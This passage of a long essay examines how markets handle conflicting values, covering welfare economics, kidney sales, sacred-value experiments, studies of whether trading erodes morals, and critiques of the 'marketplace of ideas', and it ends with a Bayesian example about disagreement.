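The reasoning is short if we leave out production. Suppose that after everyone has finished trading, an official finds a way to redistribute the goods so that Anna gains and nobody loses. Anna's new basket of goods must cost more at market prices than her old one, because otherwise she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one, because then they could have bought it, spent the change on something extra, and been better off than they were. The new baskets together must therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods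 at the same prices, so their total cost can't have changed, and no such redistribution is possible.

The theorem doesn't show that market outcomes are fair. If one woman owns nearly all the food in a country, the outcome may still be efficient, because giving a loaf to a starving man would leave her slightly worse off. An efficient market needn't reward merit either, since an heir's money buys as much as a surgeon's. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given, so a market can be efficient even if everyone prefers astrology to astronomy.

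The condition about externalities causes the most trouble when values conflict. If distress like that of Sen's prude counts as an externality, the theorem no longer applies to sales of alcohol or blasphemous books that upset the buyers' neighbours. Hayek avoids some of these problems by not relying on the theorem. He thinks competition is useful even when it is far from perfect, and he judges a market by whether it improves the chances that any person picked at random will achieve their own ends.

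### One forest, two owners

Suppose a logger expects to earn 100 by felling a forest. A worshipper believes that the forest is holy and would not let anyone fell it for any sum, but the most he can raise is 60. The result depends on who owns the forest and on how much money the worshipper has:

| Owner at the start | Most the worshipper can pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Logger | 60 | The logger turns down 60 and fells the trees. |
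| Worshipper | 60 | The worshipper turns down 100 and the forest stands. |
| Logger | 120 | The logger sells for, say, 110 and the forest stands. |

The worshipper's convictions are the same in all three cases. When he has 60, the forest survives if he owns it and is felled if the logger owns it. When his wealth doubles to 120, he can save the forest even if the logger owns it, by buying it for 110. The sale leaves the logger 10 better off than felling would have, and the worshipper has 10 left.

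If the worshipper has 60, both results are efficient. If the logger owns the forest, saving it would leave him at least 40 worse off, even if the worshipper paid him all 60. If the worshipper owns it, no payment could compensate him for losing it. The first welfare theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one owner to the other.

Economists sometimes argue, following Ronald Coase's 1960 work, that if people can bargain freely, a resource will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. This doesn't work here because there are two ways to measure how much the worshipper values the forest. He would pay at most 60 to get it, but no sum would persuade him to give it up. The two measures are usually close for something cheap and easy to replace, such as a pencil, but they can be very far apart for a holy place. Anyone who wants to say which man values the forest more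 must first choose a measure.

Two worshippers with 60 each could buy the forest together. But if a thousand people hold it sacred, each has a reason to let the others pay, because a standing forest is there for everyone, whether or not they paid. Their grandchildren also have an interest in the forest but can't bid for it.

Hayek knew that the strength of demand depends on people's incomes, which come from the market. He concluded that nobody should judge a market by how well it satisfies any particular ranking of ends, and that policy should aim to improve everyone's chances in the long run. This might persuade somebody who didn't yet know what he would believe or own, but it is less persuasive to the worshipper, who knows what he believes and has only one holy forest to lose. He could also object that even if nobody chose the overall distribution of wealth, somebody, perhaps a court or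 a king who gave the land away, decided that the logger owned this forest. He may even deny that anyone can own a holy place.

The market in this example is neutral about people's reasons. An offer of 60 from a worshipper counts as much as 60 from a hotel chain, and no official has to decide whether the forest is holy. This resembles the formal neutrality of majority rule, except that people have equal votes but unequal amounts of money. The market is not neutral between rich and poor, or between those who start with property and those who don't. It also favours people who are willing to put a price on their values. The logger loses nothing by doing this, but the worshipper may think it blasphemous.

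### Selling a kidney

The forest example assumes that people may buy and sell forests. With some goods, people disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to sell them. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, with Iran as the best-known exception, even though a willing seller and a dying buyer would both expect to gain. A healthy person can usually live with one kidney, and many patients die while waiting for a transplant.

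In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Repugnance varies with time and place. Christians in medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, which is now ordinary banking. Californians voted in 1998 to ban selling horse meat for human consumption, though French butchers sell it. Roth thinks market designers have to take repugnance as seriously as technical constraints, though he doesn't treat it as proof that a sale is wrong.

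People sometimes object to an exchange only when money changes hands. Roth helped design kidney exchanges for patients whose relatives want to donate but are not a match. In this form of barter, a woman might give a kidney to a stranger, whose wife gives one to the woman's husband. Many people who reject kidney sales accept these exchanges, so their objection can't be to exchange itself.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers an explanation for such reactions. She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a hammer, love a child, respect a colleague and revere a holy place. In her view, market norms suit things that we merely use, because a buyer may do what she likes with her purchase without explaining herself to anyone. On this view, even a very high price can be the wrong way to value something.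 A woman who gives her brother a kidney expresses her love for him, and a payment would turn the gift into something else.

People disagree about which goods call for which attitude. Someone who sells a kidney to pay for his daughter's education may also be acting out of love. People buy Bibles without coming to think of scripture as mere merchandise.

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the political philosopher Michael Sandel separates two objections to markets in goods such as kidneys. The fairness objection is that poor people who sell their kidneys may not be choosing freely, so it wouldn't apply in a society where nobody was desperate. The corruption objection would still apply there, because Sandel thinks a trade in kidneys encourages people to see human beings as collections of spare parts. He wants citizens to argue openly about what goods mean and how to value them, and complains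 that leaving these questions to the market lets them avoid the argument.

Debra Satz, another philosopher, tries to do without a theory of what goods mean. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she looks for four features that make a market "noxious": participants know too little about what they are agreeing to, some are much more vulnerable than others, the trade does extreme harm to individuals, or it does extreme harm to society, especially by undermining people's equal standing. Kidney sales can have all four. Goyal and colleagues (2002) surveyed 305 people who had sold a kidney in Chennai, India. Of these, 96 per cent said they had sold to pay off debts, three quarters were still in debt, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling to others.

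Satz also argues that a legal market can harm people who want nothing to do with it, which answers the common argument that such people can stay out of it. Where selling kidneys is legal, a moneylender can treat a kidney as security for a loan. A debtor who wants to keep both kidneys may then find it harder to borrow, or come under pressure to sell.

Supporters of a legal market can reply that the sellers in Chennai suffered because the trade was unregulated and mostly illegal. A public agency could pay a high price, provide medical care for life and give the kidneys to the patients who needed them most. This is a good reply to much of Satz's argument, which depends on conditions that governments could change, but it does not answer Sandel's corruption objection. However, a ban based on that objection requires everyone to live by a contested view of the human body, so it violates neutrality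 of justification. Satz's argument is more likely to persuade people with different value systems, though it also relies on a value, equal standing, and it justifies a ban only while the harmful conditions last.

### Offering money for sacred land

The corruption objection includes the testable claim that putting a price on something can change how people respond to it. Sandel cites a 1993 survey in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village the government was considering as a nuclear waste site. Economists asked residents whether they would accept the waste, and 51 per cent said yes. When the economists added an annual payment to the proposal, support fell to 25 per cent.

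Values at the centre of a violent conflict provide a harder test. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people who claimed to hold such values often gave way when the stakes rose, and some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred". For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

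All the participants opposed the compromises in the survey. Some also said they would reject a compromise no matter how much it benefited their people. Ginges and colleagues call these participants "moral absolutists". This group included 46 per cent of the settlers on the question of giving up land, 54 per cent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return, and about 80 per cent of the refugees on the right to return.

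Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version of one deal for settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a payment from the United States to Israel of a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This made little practical difference, because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel. The deals for Palestinians followed the same pattern. In one, they would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and the version with money added 1,000 dollars a year for each Palestinian family for ten years.

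Participants who opposed compromise but were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence when the deal included a material benefit, as a merchant would expect. For absolutists, the same benefit increased both anger and support for violence. This happened even when the benefit was a life free from war and terrorism, so they were not reacting only to offers of money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds that settlers would intensely support violence by three quarters. They also almost halved the odds that Palestinian students would feel intense anger and disgust, and that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack. Participants did not seem more confident that the deal would succeed, so the concessions apparently mattered for their own sake.

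The survey asked about imaginary deals, and people may behave differently when offered a real one. But the samples came from groups central to the conflict, and the pattern appeared in several experiments. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod followed up by interviewing leaders on the two sides and looking for ways to reframe such disputes. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of the same line of research, still warns that material incentives can backfire and that businesslike negotiation is likely to fail.

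So people with sacred values may still bargain, but for something other than money. The absolutists softened when their opponents gave up something sacred in return, which no third party could have bought for them. Supporters of an official church who would take a cash grant as an insult might similarly respond better to a public acknowledgement from their opponents that they were giving up something of great worth.

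### Does trading weaken moral restraint?

Markets might also gradually change people's values by accustoming them to ignore how their trades affect others. As recently as September 2026, McRorie argued in *Markets and Moral Formation* that it was time for an "empirical turn" in the debate. The best-known experiment is reported in Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013).

Falk and Szech offered people in Bonn money in exchange for the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and cared for the ones participants saved. When people decided alone, 46 per cent chose 10 euros over the mouse. In a two-person market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed; 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list*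 (2013) describes a third group, which traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. The share rose to 76 per cent in that market, and The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported an average price of 5.10 euros.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that traders excuse themselves by thinking that somebody else will buy or sell if they don't. But 22 per cent of traders in the two-person market and 24 per cent in the larger one never traded, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Markets Tempt*.

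The falling price is weak evidence of moral decline, because with nine sellers and only seven buyers, sellers would undercut each other whatever they were selling. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, whose own experiment is described below, cite Sutter and colleagues' *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (2020) for the finding that prices can fall without moral erosion.

A more serious problem is that people who decided alone chose once, whereas those in the markets traded over ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some participants decided alone and others bargained in a two-person market, and within each group some did so once and others ten times.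 The table gives the percentage who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

Comparing one decision alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. The ten-round figures also use the lowest price each person accepted in any round, so someone who held out nine times and gave in once counts as having given in. If we use each person's median price instead, both ten-round figures fall to about 57 per cent, which is still higher than the figure for a single round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another.

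A single experiment can also mislead because of its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had independent research teams design tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. Some designs measured cheating, others generosity or donations to charity. On average, competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effects varied between designs by about twice that amount, so some reasonable designs would probably show that competition improves behaviour. A single experiment therefore can't prove that markets corrupt people, or that they don't.

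Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested the excuse that somebody else will trade anyway. Each trade in their experiment cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only a single unit, so someone who refused could reduce the total. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so refusing made no difference. When the gains were tiny and the harm comparatively large, 16 per cent tried to trade in the first market and 83 per cent in the second. Compared with people who decided alone and repeated their choices as often, traders in the first market still showed some moral erosion, which Bartling and colleagues did not find. In the second, people traded as if they didn't care about the vaccines at all.

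Yet participants in both markets considered the trades about equally inappropriate. The second market changed their behavior far more than their beliefs. Ziegler and colleagues also gave some traders information that led them to expect others to trade, and those traders became more active.

People whose values forbid a trade that others accept can refuse to take part in it. But a shopkeeper's refusal to sell alcohol won't reduce drinking if the shop next door has plenty in stock. She can live by her convictions in such a market as long as they concern only her own conduct. If she believes that nobody should sell alcohol, she has to persuade her neighbours or seek a law against it.

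## The marketplace of ideas: its origin and its assumptions

Many liberals describe arguments over moral questions, such as whether anyone should sell alcohol, as a "marketplace of ideas". In this analogy, free competition between opinions favours the true or the best ones, as free markets favour the best goods. If that is right, a state can justifiably stay out of religious and moral disputes, because the better view will win without its help.

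### From Milton to the Supreme Court

Judges and scholars usually trace the idea to *Areopagitica*, which the poet John Milton wrote in 1644 against Parliament's order that no book be printed without a licence. "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" he asked. But Milton contrasted ideas with goods. Coase (1974), in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, quotes his remark that truth and understanding are "not such wares as to be monopolised", and that Parliament should not license knowledge like broadcloth. Milton also thought that truth often looked less plausible than error when it was new, so a censor would be especially likely to ban it. And he did not want to let everyone compete. As Khorasanee (2024) points out in *A Marketplace for Honest Ideas*, he was willing to suppress Catholicism because he believed it would suppress every other religion.

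John Stuart Mill made the fullest case for open debate in *On Liberty* (1859). Ingber's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984) summarises the case in three parts. A silenced opinion may be true. It may be partly true, in which case only a clash with the accepted opinion will reveal what each side has right. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear anyone challenge the truth will come to hold it as a prejudice.

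Neither Mill nor Milton called this a market, as Sparrow and Goodin (2001) note in *The Competition of Ideas*, citing the philosopher Jill Gordon. The word fits Mill's views poorly. He described the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution as a pleasant falsehood. He also thought that if either side of a debate deserved special encouragement, it was the minority, whereas an ordinary market gives no such help to products that few people want.

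Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, cite a historian who found that Puritans, printers and politicians in colonial America continually argued that truth wins in open competition. Thomas Jefferson included the argument in his Virginia bill for religious freedom, which James Madison steered into law in 1786.

Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared open debate to a market in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The Court upheld prison sentences of up to twenty years for a group of Russian immigrants whose leaflets denounced the sending of American troops to Russia. Holmes wrote that time had upset many "fighting faiths", and that the best test of an idea's truth was its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He had also told his colleagues that the Constitution did not require laissez-faire economics, so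 he was not applying a general faith in free markets.

According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, the modern wording comes from Justice William O. Douglas in *United States v. Rumely* (1953). The case concerned a man who had refused to tell a congressional committee who was buying his organisation's political books in bulk. Douglas wrote that such a publisher "bids for the minds of men in the marketplace of ideas". By 1969 the Court was describing the First Amendment's purpose as preserving this marketplace, in which truth would ultimately prevail. It did so while upholding a regulation that required broadcasters to give airtime to people they had attacked on air.

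### Three claims in one phrase

People who invoke Holmes's marketplace of ideas may mean that competition finds the truth, that it does so less badly than a censor would, or that in politics "true" can only mean "what wins".

The claim that competition finds the truth is empirical, but it is hard to test. Ingber observes that critics cite the rise of Nazism as a counterexample, while defenders answer that truth wins in the long run but never say how long that is. This answer is also little comfort to people harmed by a false doctrine in the meantime. Blocher (2019), in *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, notes that these people are likely to be marginalised already.

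The claim that competition is less bad than censorship is easier to defend, because its defenders need only show that officials are no better than ordinary people at recognising truth. A Catholic who is certain of his faith can accept this, because the next censor might be a Protestant. Ingber objects that if officials are too fallible to regulate opinions, they should be too fallible to regulate anything else. Mill's answer was that people may act on their best judgement as long as everyone else remains free to contradict it. On this view, open debate is what entitles a government to make its other decisions. This is a strong argument against banning opinions, but it applies less to rules that ban none, such as limits on campaign spending.

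The claim that "true" can only mean "what wins" is the strangest of the three, and Holmes came close to making it. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court upheld the conviction of a socialist who had published a manifesto calling for revolution. Holmes, dissenting again, wrote that if the community's dominant forces were destined to accept the dictatorship of the proletariat, free speech meant that such beliefs should be "given their chance and have their way". He didn't say that winning would make communism true. But in a 1929 letter that Blocher quotes, he defined truth as whatever he couldn't help believing, with a tacit bet on what most of the people he counted would eventually be unable to help believing.

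This version seems suited to disputes about values because it works even if there are no moral truths, but it also makes the market infallible by definition. Blocher objects that it labels the majority's opinion as true, which defines truth instead of testing it. No supporter of an official church could believe that a duty to God depends on majority opinion. If the church's supporters lost the public debate, won it back twenty years later and then lost it again, this view would imply that they were wrong, then right, then wrong, although only the number of people who agreed with them had changed.

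Holmes's *Gitlow* dissent is more convincing as a view about who may govern than as one about truth. If most citizens come to want communism, they may have a right to try it, whether or not its doctrines are true. But a proletarian dictatorship would probably not allow another free debate, so the people it persuaded would have no way to change their minds.

### What a market needs

Sparrow and Goodin ask what the analogy would mean if we took it literally. They list the conditions economists set for a market to exist and work well, and look for their counterparts in the exchange of ideas. The table covers the main conditions.

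| Condition | Nearest counterpart for ideas | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: sellers own what they sell | Copyright and patents | Hardly. An author owns her wording, but nobody owns the argument. |
| Exclusion: people who don't pay go without | Paywalls and lecture fees | No. Readers pass on what they have learned to people who paid nothing. |
| A price | Money, attention or strength of belief | No. Money buys the book and not the idea, and one person's fervent belief leaves no less for others. |
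| Free entry | Freedom to publish | Partly. Speaking is cheap, but reaching millions of people is usually expensive. |
| No dominant seller | Many churches, parties and newspapers | Often not. Large bodies of opinion attract members because they are large. |
| Informed buyers | Listeners who can judge what they hear | No. Someone who knew enough to judge a new idea perfectly would have no need to hear it. |

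Sparrow and Goodin point out that nobody owes John Rawls royalties for discussing the original position in their own words. Someone who explains the idea to a friend still has it afterwards, whereas a baker who sells a loaf no longer has the loaf.

They try two less obvious models. An idea might resemble a franchise such as McDonald's, which lets many people use the same package at once. This fits creeds quite well because they are bundles of doctrine, but a church cannot stop outsiders from borrowing its teachings. An idea might also resemble a telephone network, which becomes more useful to each member as others join. Existing members have a reason to let newcomers in for free, so it doesn't matter that they can't charge.

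The network model is the most plausible of these for value systems. Keeping the Sabbath is easier for a family in a town where the shops close and the neighbours keep it too. But markets with network effects tend towards monopoly. If a creed is attractive partly because it is already common, its success is poor evidence that it is better than its rivals, and a small sect may fail there only because it is small.

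Sparrow and Goodin also consider a market in which people who promote ideas compete for followers. This describes parties and churches better than a market in which listeners compete for ideas. Competing for followers gives promoters reasons to flatter their audience, smear their opponents, or offer supporters jobs. Such competition may give people the ideas they want, and could do so efficiently under ideal conditions, but those ideas need not be true.

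Competition by itself doesn't guarantee a good result, even if a defender could fairly say that no metaphor fits exactly and that "market" is only a vivid word for competition. The first welfare theorem guarantees only efficiency, and only under conditions like those in the table, so a defender who drops the conditions can't rely on it.

Sparrow and Goodin prefer the metaphor of a garden, where an idea may wither because the soil doesn't suit it and a gardener sometimes has to protect seedlings or pull up weeds. They admit that this leaves open who the gardener should be. In a society divided over religion, each side would want that role and would see the other's doctrines as ideas to remove.

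### What even a perfect market would supply

Suppose that ideas did meet all the conditions. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, examine the thesis that people would hold more true beliefs in total if only market forces regulated speech. The core of their argument against it, which Sparrow and Goodin also set out, has five steps:

1. Assume a perfectly competitive market in ideas.
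2. By the welfare theorem, such a market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.
3. "Gain" here means getting more of what one prefers, whatever that is.
4. Sellers therefore supply truth only to the extent that buyers prefer it to other things, such as comfort or entertainment.
5. The market therefore produces as much true belief as possible only if its buyers want truth and nothing else.

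For example, suppose a reader would pay 2 for an accurate report on her party's record in office and 5 for a flattering one. Each costs 1 to produce, and competition pushes both prices down to 1. She would gain 1 from the accurate report and 4 from the flattering one, so she buys the flattering one. The market has worked perfectly, and an official who forced her to take the accurate report instead would make her worse off by her own standards.

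Goldman and Cox also point out that real buyers of news may be unable to tell whether it is true even after reading it, so they can't reward the honest seller even if truth is all they want. Someone who buys a toaster, by contrast, can find out whether it works by using it.

Goldman and Cox compare the free market in speech with how courts handle speech. American federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury, which would be an odd rule if unregulated speech were always the best route to truth. But they describe most such counterexamples as debatable, and they accept that a state may be neither impartial nor fully competent as a judge of truth. Their argument therefore defeats the claim that a free market in ideas must find the truth, but does much less to weaken the claim that censorship would be worse.

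The philosopher Daniel Williams took the point about demand further in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022). People often want to believe something because it flatters them or pleases their friends, but they usually can't believe it without arguments that look respectable to themselves and others. Writers, broadcasters and academics compete to supply these arguments, and their audiences reward them with money, attention and status. The historian Daniel Rodgers, whom *Post Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas* quotes, had a similar worry when he called the internet a machine for telling people what they want to hear.

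If Williams is right, stronger competition may give people better arguments for what they already believed. This seems particularly likely with values, because no simple test would show that the seller is wrong. But a rationalisation is more useful if it can withstand an opponent's questions, so people who regularly meet opponents have some reason to look for good arguments, while people who never meet any can manage with bad ones.

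### Who gets a hearing

Ingber mainly objects that the market favours whoever is already established. The theory dates from a time of pamphlets and town meetings, when most people who wanted to speak could find an audience. By 1984 a few companies controlled the television networks, and poor or unpopular groups could rarely afford to reach the public. Ingber adds that listeners judge ideas by how they are presented, and that their class and experience influence what they find believable. If people's experiences leave them with irreconcilable views of the truth, he argues, one view will prevail through power rather than reason.

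Ingber also thinks the courts protected speech mainly when it was harmless. Under a test Holmes devised, the government could punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. Ingber gives the example of a speech against military service. A speaker could legally deliver it to hostile veterans, but delivering the same speech to students of draft age might be a crime, because they might act on it. Holmes defended the leaflets in *Abrams* partly by arguing that they were silly and their author unknown.

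In 1977 the American Nazi Party wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, which had a large Jewish community. Many journalists thought the town should allow the march because hardly anyone would pay attention. Ingber replies that if the authorities could tolerate Nazi ideas because nobody was going to consider them, the marketplace wasn't testing those ideas. One could answer that the public had already considered Nazism and rejected it. But the residents of Skokie reasonably asked why anyone should give genocide another chance to win.

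Some of this criticism has dated. Even before Ingber wrote, the Supreme Court had narrowed the exception for dangerous speech. Goldman and Baker (2020), in *Free Speech, Fake News, and Democracy*, explain that since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Court has protected even the advocacy of crime unless harm is imminent. The internet has made publishing almost free, though some speakers still reach far larger audiences than others. Views without establishment support also sometimes win. When Gallup first asked Americans about same-sex marriage in 1996, 27 per cent supported it, and both main parties and most large churches were opposed. By the early 2020s support was around 70 per cent. So the market can't be as closed as Ingber's strongest statements imply, even if its best-known voices still have an enormous advantage.

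Ingber thinks the marketplace of ideas is unfair, but he examines proposals to correct it and rejects them as unworkable or dangerous. He trusts no authority, including the state, to improve it.

### Rules for goods and rules for ideas

Coase thought it was inconsistent to regulate the market for goods but not the market for ideas. In his account, educated people in 1974 believed that officials were competent to inspect goods but foolish or corrupt when they inspected books. They also believed that consumers who couldn't choose a product sensibly could choose wisely between political doctrines. He saw no fundamental difference between the two markets and thought governments should use the same approach to set rules for both, even if the resulting rules differed.

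Coase argued that this approach, applied evenly, makes the case for intervention stronger for ideas than for goods. People who spread a proposal don't have to compensate anyone it harms and don't collect the value of its benefits, so ideas have large externalities. Consumers are also at least as ignorant about policies as about products. Coase explained the double standard by saying that intellectuals were protecting their own trade. He noted that British newspapers, despite their talk of press freedom, had accepted the BBC's broadcasting monopoly. For years the BBC could not broadcast news before the evening, which protected newspaper sales.

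The demand for consistency could justify regulating speech more or regulating soap less. A consistent approach can still treat the two differently if the regulators' motives differ, because a ministry that inspects political books is judging its own critics, while one that inspects soap has little to fear from what it finds. Coase's argument from externalities also depends on agreement about what counts as harm, which is as hard to reach for blasphemous pamphlets as it was for Sen's private sphere.

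Khorasanee accepts the comparison with markets but says that its admirers wrongly assume markets succeed because nobody regulates them, when real markets have strict rules against deception. In one English case, the owners of a flat painted over dry rot before the buyers' surveyor arrived. The court called this fraud, even though the buyers could have asked for a guarantee or looked harder. The rules protect large companies too. Hewlett Packard bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011, wrote off most of the price, and later won a civil fraud case against two former Autonomy executives.

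The rules even cover speech to the general public. In 2018 Elon Musk falsely announced on Twitter that he had secured the funding to buy out Tesla's shareholders. He and the company each paid 20 million dollars to settle with the regulator, although nobody accused either of using the message to sell shares.

Khorasanee explains these rules with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay full price for a good one. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so most of the cars left on the market are bad. Rules against lying let buyers trust what sellers tell them. *The Worst Test of Truth* draws a similar lesson from American law, where the rules on mail fraud and securities are based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying truth. Khorasanee concludes that if public debate resembles a market,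 it should also have rules about honesty.

Goldman and Baker propose one such rule. They argue that the First Amendment should allow laws against some kinds of false campaign statement. More than a dozen American states had such laws, but courts have struck down those in Washington and Minnesota. The usual objection is that somebody must decide what is false. Goldman and Baker quote the legal scholar Harry Kalven, who thought that the state should not "umpire the truth or falsity of doctrine". Khorasanee takes the risk of abuse seriously and suggests that rules should depend on how many people a speaker can reach and what is at stake. He also draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who would target only people who assert what they don't believe.

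That restriction makes the proposal safer, but it also means the rules would do little about conflicts of value. Most people who say that the nation owes God public worship are sincere, and so are most people who deny it. Honesty rules could stop one side from inventing a quotation from the other side's bishop, which would be useful because arguments about values include many factual claims. But the rules could not help anyone choose between two sincere and incompatible convictions.

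Blocher defends free speech differently, replacing truth as the goal with justified true belief. In an example he borrows from Plato's *Meno*, a man who guesses the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as a man who knows it, but Socrates thinks the guess is worth less because no reasons tie it down. A doctor and a palm reader may likewise make the same prediction about an operation, but only the doctor has good grounds for it. On this view, free speech is valuable partly because it supports the habits and institutions, such as universities and professions, that give people good reasons for their beliefs. Better reasons are the aim of the system, as truth was for Holmes's followers, but speakers don't need good reasons to be protected.

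This helps answer some of the earlier criticism, because a debate may improve both sides' reasons without bringing them any closer together. But Blocher concedes that political opinion may deserve protection on other grounds, and he doubts that any amount of competition could establish the truth about whether to regulate abortion or guns further. His approach is also open to MacIntyre's objection that rival traditions disagree about what a good reason is, and so about who is the doctor and who is the palm reader.

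### When the ideas are values

Open debate can settle a conflict of values only if there is an answer to find, the parties share standards for judging it, they can bear to lose the argument, and they accept the rules of the debate. Defenders of open debate can usually take these conditions for granted in physics. The American controversy over slavery before the Civil War is a useful test of all four, because we know how it ended and hardly anyone now doubts which side was right.

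That lack of doubt supports the assumption that there was an answer. People today think slavery was already wrong in 1830, when most white Southerners accepted it, and didn't become wrong only when its opponents won. So they can't also think that "true" in politics only means "what wins". But one moral question having an answer doesn't show that they all do. If Berlin was right about value pluralism, both sides of a debate about an official church could come to understand what they would be giving up and still not learn from the debate what to choose.

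Even in a largely Protestant country, shared standards were hard to find. In 1845 two Baptist ministers, Richard Fuller of South Carolina and Francis Wayland of Rhode Island, published an exchange of letters on whether the Bible permitted slavery. They were courteous and well informed, and both accepted scripture as the highest authority, but they disagreed about how to read it. Fuller argued that God could not have allowed the patriarchs and the early Christians to own slaves if slavery were always a sin. Wayland answered that the Bible's moral principles condemned slavery even though no verse banned it. Neither persuaded the other, and the Baptists split into northern and southern bodies the same year. Some radical abolitionists said they would reject the Bible if it supported slavery, which left them with even less in common with Fuller.

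Both sides also had a lot to lose. A physicist who is wrong about a particle can publish a correction and keep her job, but a planter who lost the argument about slavery stood to lose most of his wealth and his social position. An enslaved man whose side lost would remain a slave, and so would his children. People with this much at stake have strong reasons to resist a good argument, and the planters could pay well for the rationalisations that Williams describes.

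Governments can sometimes make defeat easier to accept by compensating the losing side. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside 20 million pounds for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Many abolitionists hated paying compensation for what they regarded as theft, but the payment helped the law to pass. Abraham Lincoln made a similar offer in 1862 to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, and they turned it down. Southern planters had far more power in their own country than Caribbean planters had in London, so they had less reason to settle.

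The rules of debate were in dispute almost from the start. In 1835 a mob in Charleston seized abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. Several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and southern courts did not let them testify against whites, so the people who knew most about slavery could hardly take part. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Slaveholders defended such measures by saying that abolitionist writing would start a revolt, so they saw it as a physical threat rather than a contribution to debate. They would have thought that an official who insisted on free discussion was siding with their enemies.

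Ingber thinks arguments about procedure usually protect the status quo by distracting people from the real issue. The ban on petitions had nearly the opposite effect. John Quincy Adams, the former president, spent years fighting it in the House and won support from northerners who had shown little interest in slavery but were angry that Congress would not read their petitions.

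## What open debate does to disagreement: models and experiments

A war ended American slavery, so the case cannot show what debate alone would have achieved. To try to isolate the effect of debate, economists have built models of people who share evidence, and political scientists have run experiments in which people hear more from the other side or less from their own.

Debate can change people's factual beliefs, their moral or political positions, and their feelings about opponents, and any one of these can change without the others. A supporter of an official church might learn that Pennsylvania kept the peace without one and still want the church. Or she might keep all her opinions but dislike her opponents less. Political scientists call dislike of the other party "affective polarization". They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the party from 0 (very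 cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Reading the same evidence

Suppose Ruth and Daniel disagree about Patrick Henry's claim that an official church helps keep the peace. Ruth thinks the claim is 80 per cent likely to be true and Daniel 20 per cent. A historian gives them a list of countries with official churches. Both expect about 70 per cent of such countries to be peaceful if Henry was right, and about 30 per cent if he was wrong.

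Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each peaceful country multiplies a person's odds on Henry's claim by 7/3, and each violent one multiplies them by 3/7. If the list has 14 peaceful countries and 6 violent ones, six of each cancel out, leaving eight peaceful ones. Ruth and Daniel therefore both multiply their odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 880. Ruth's odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 3,500 to 1, and Daniel's rise from 1 to 4 to about 220 to 1. Both are now at least 99.5 per cent sure that Henry was right.

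But the historian may be a contrarian who picks countries that go against the full record. In that case, 30 per cent of the countries on her list would be peaceful if Henry was right, and 70 per cent if he was wrong. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that Ruth and Daniel each give Henry's claim, depending on how much they trust the historian.

| | Ruth | Daniel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
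| Before they see the list | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both are certain the list is fair | 99.97 | 99.5 | 0.4 |
| Both are 90 per cent sure it is fair | 97 | 69 | 28 |
| Ruth is 90 per cent sure, Daniel 20 per cent | 97 | 6 | 91 |

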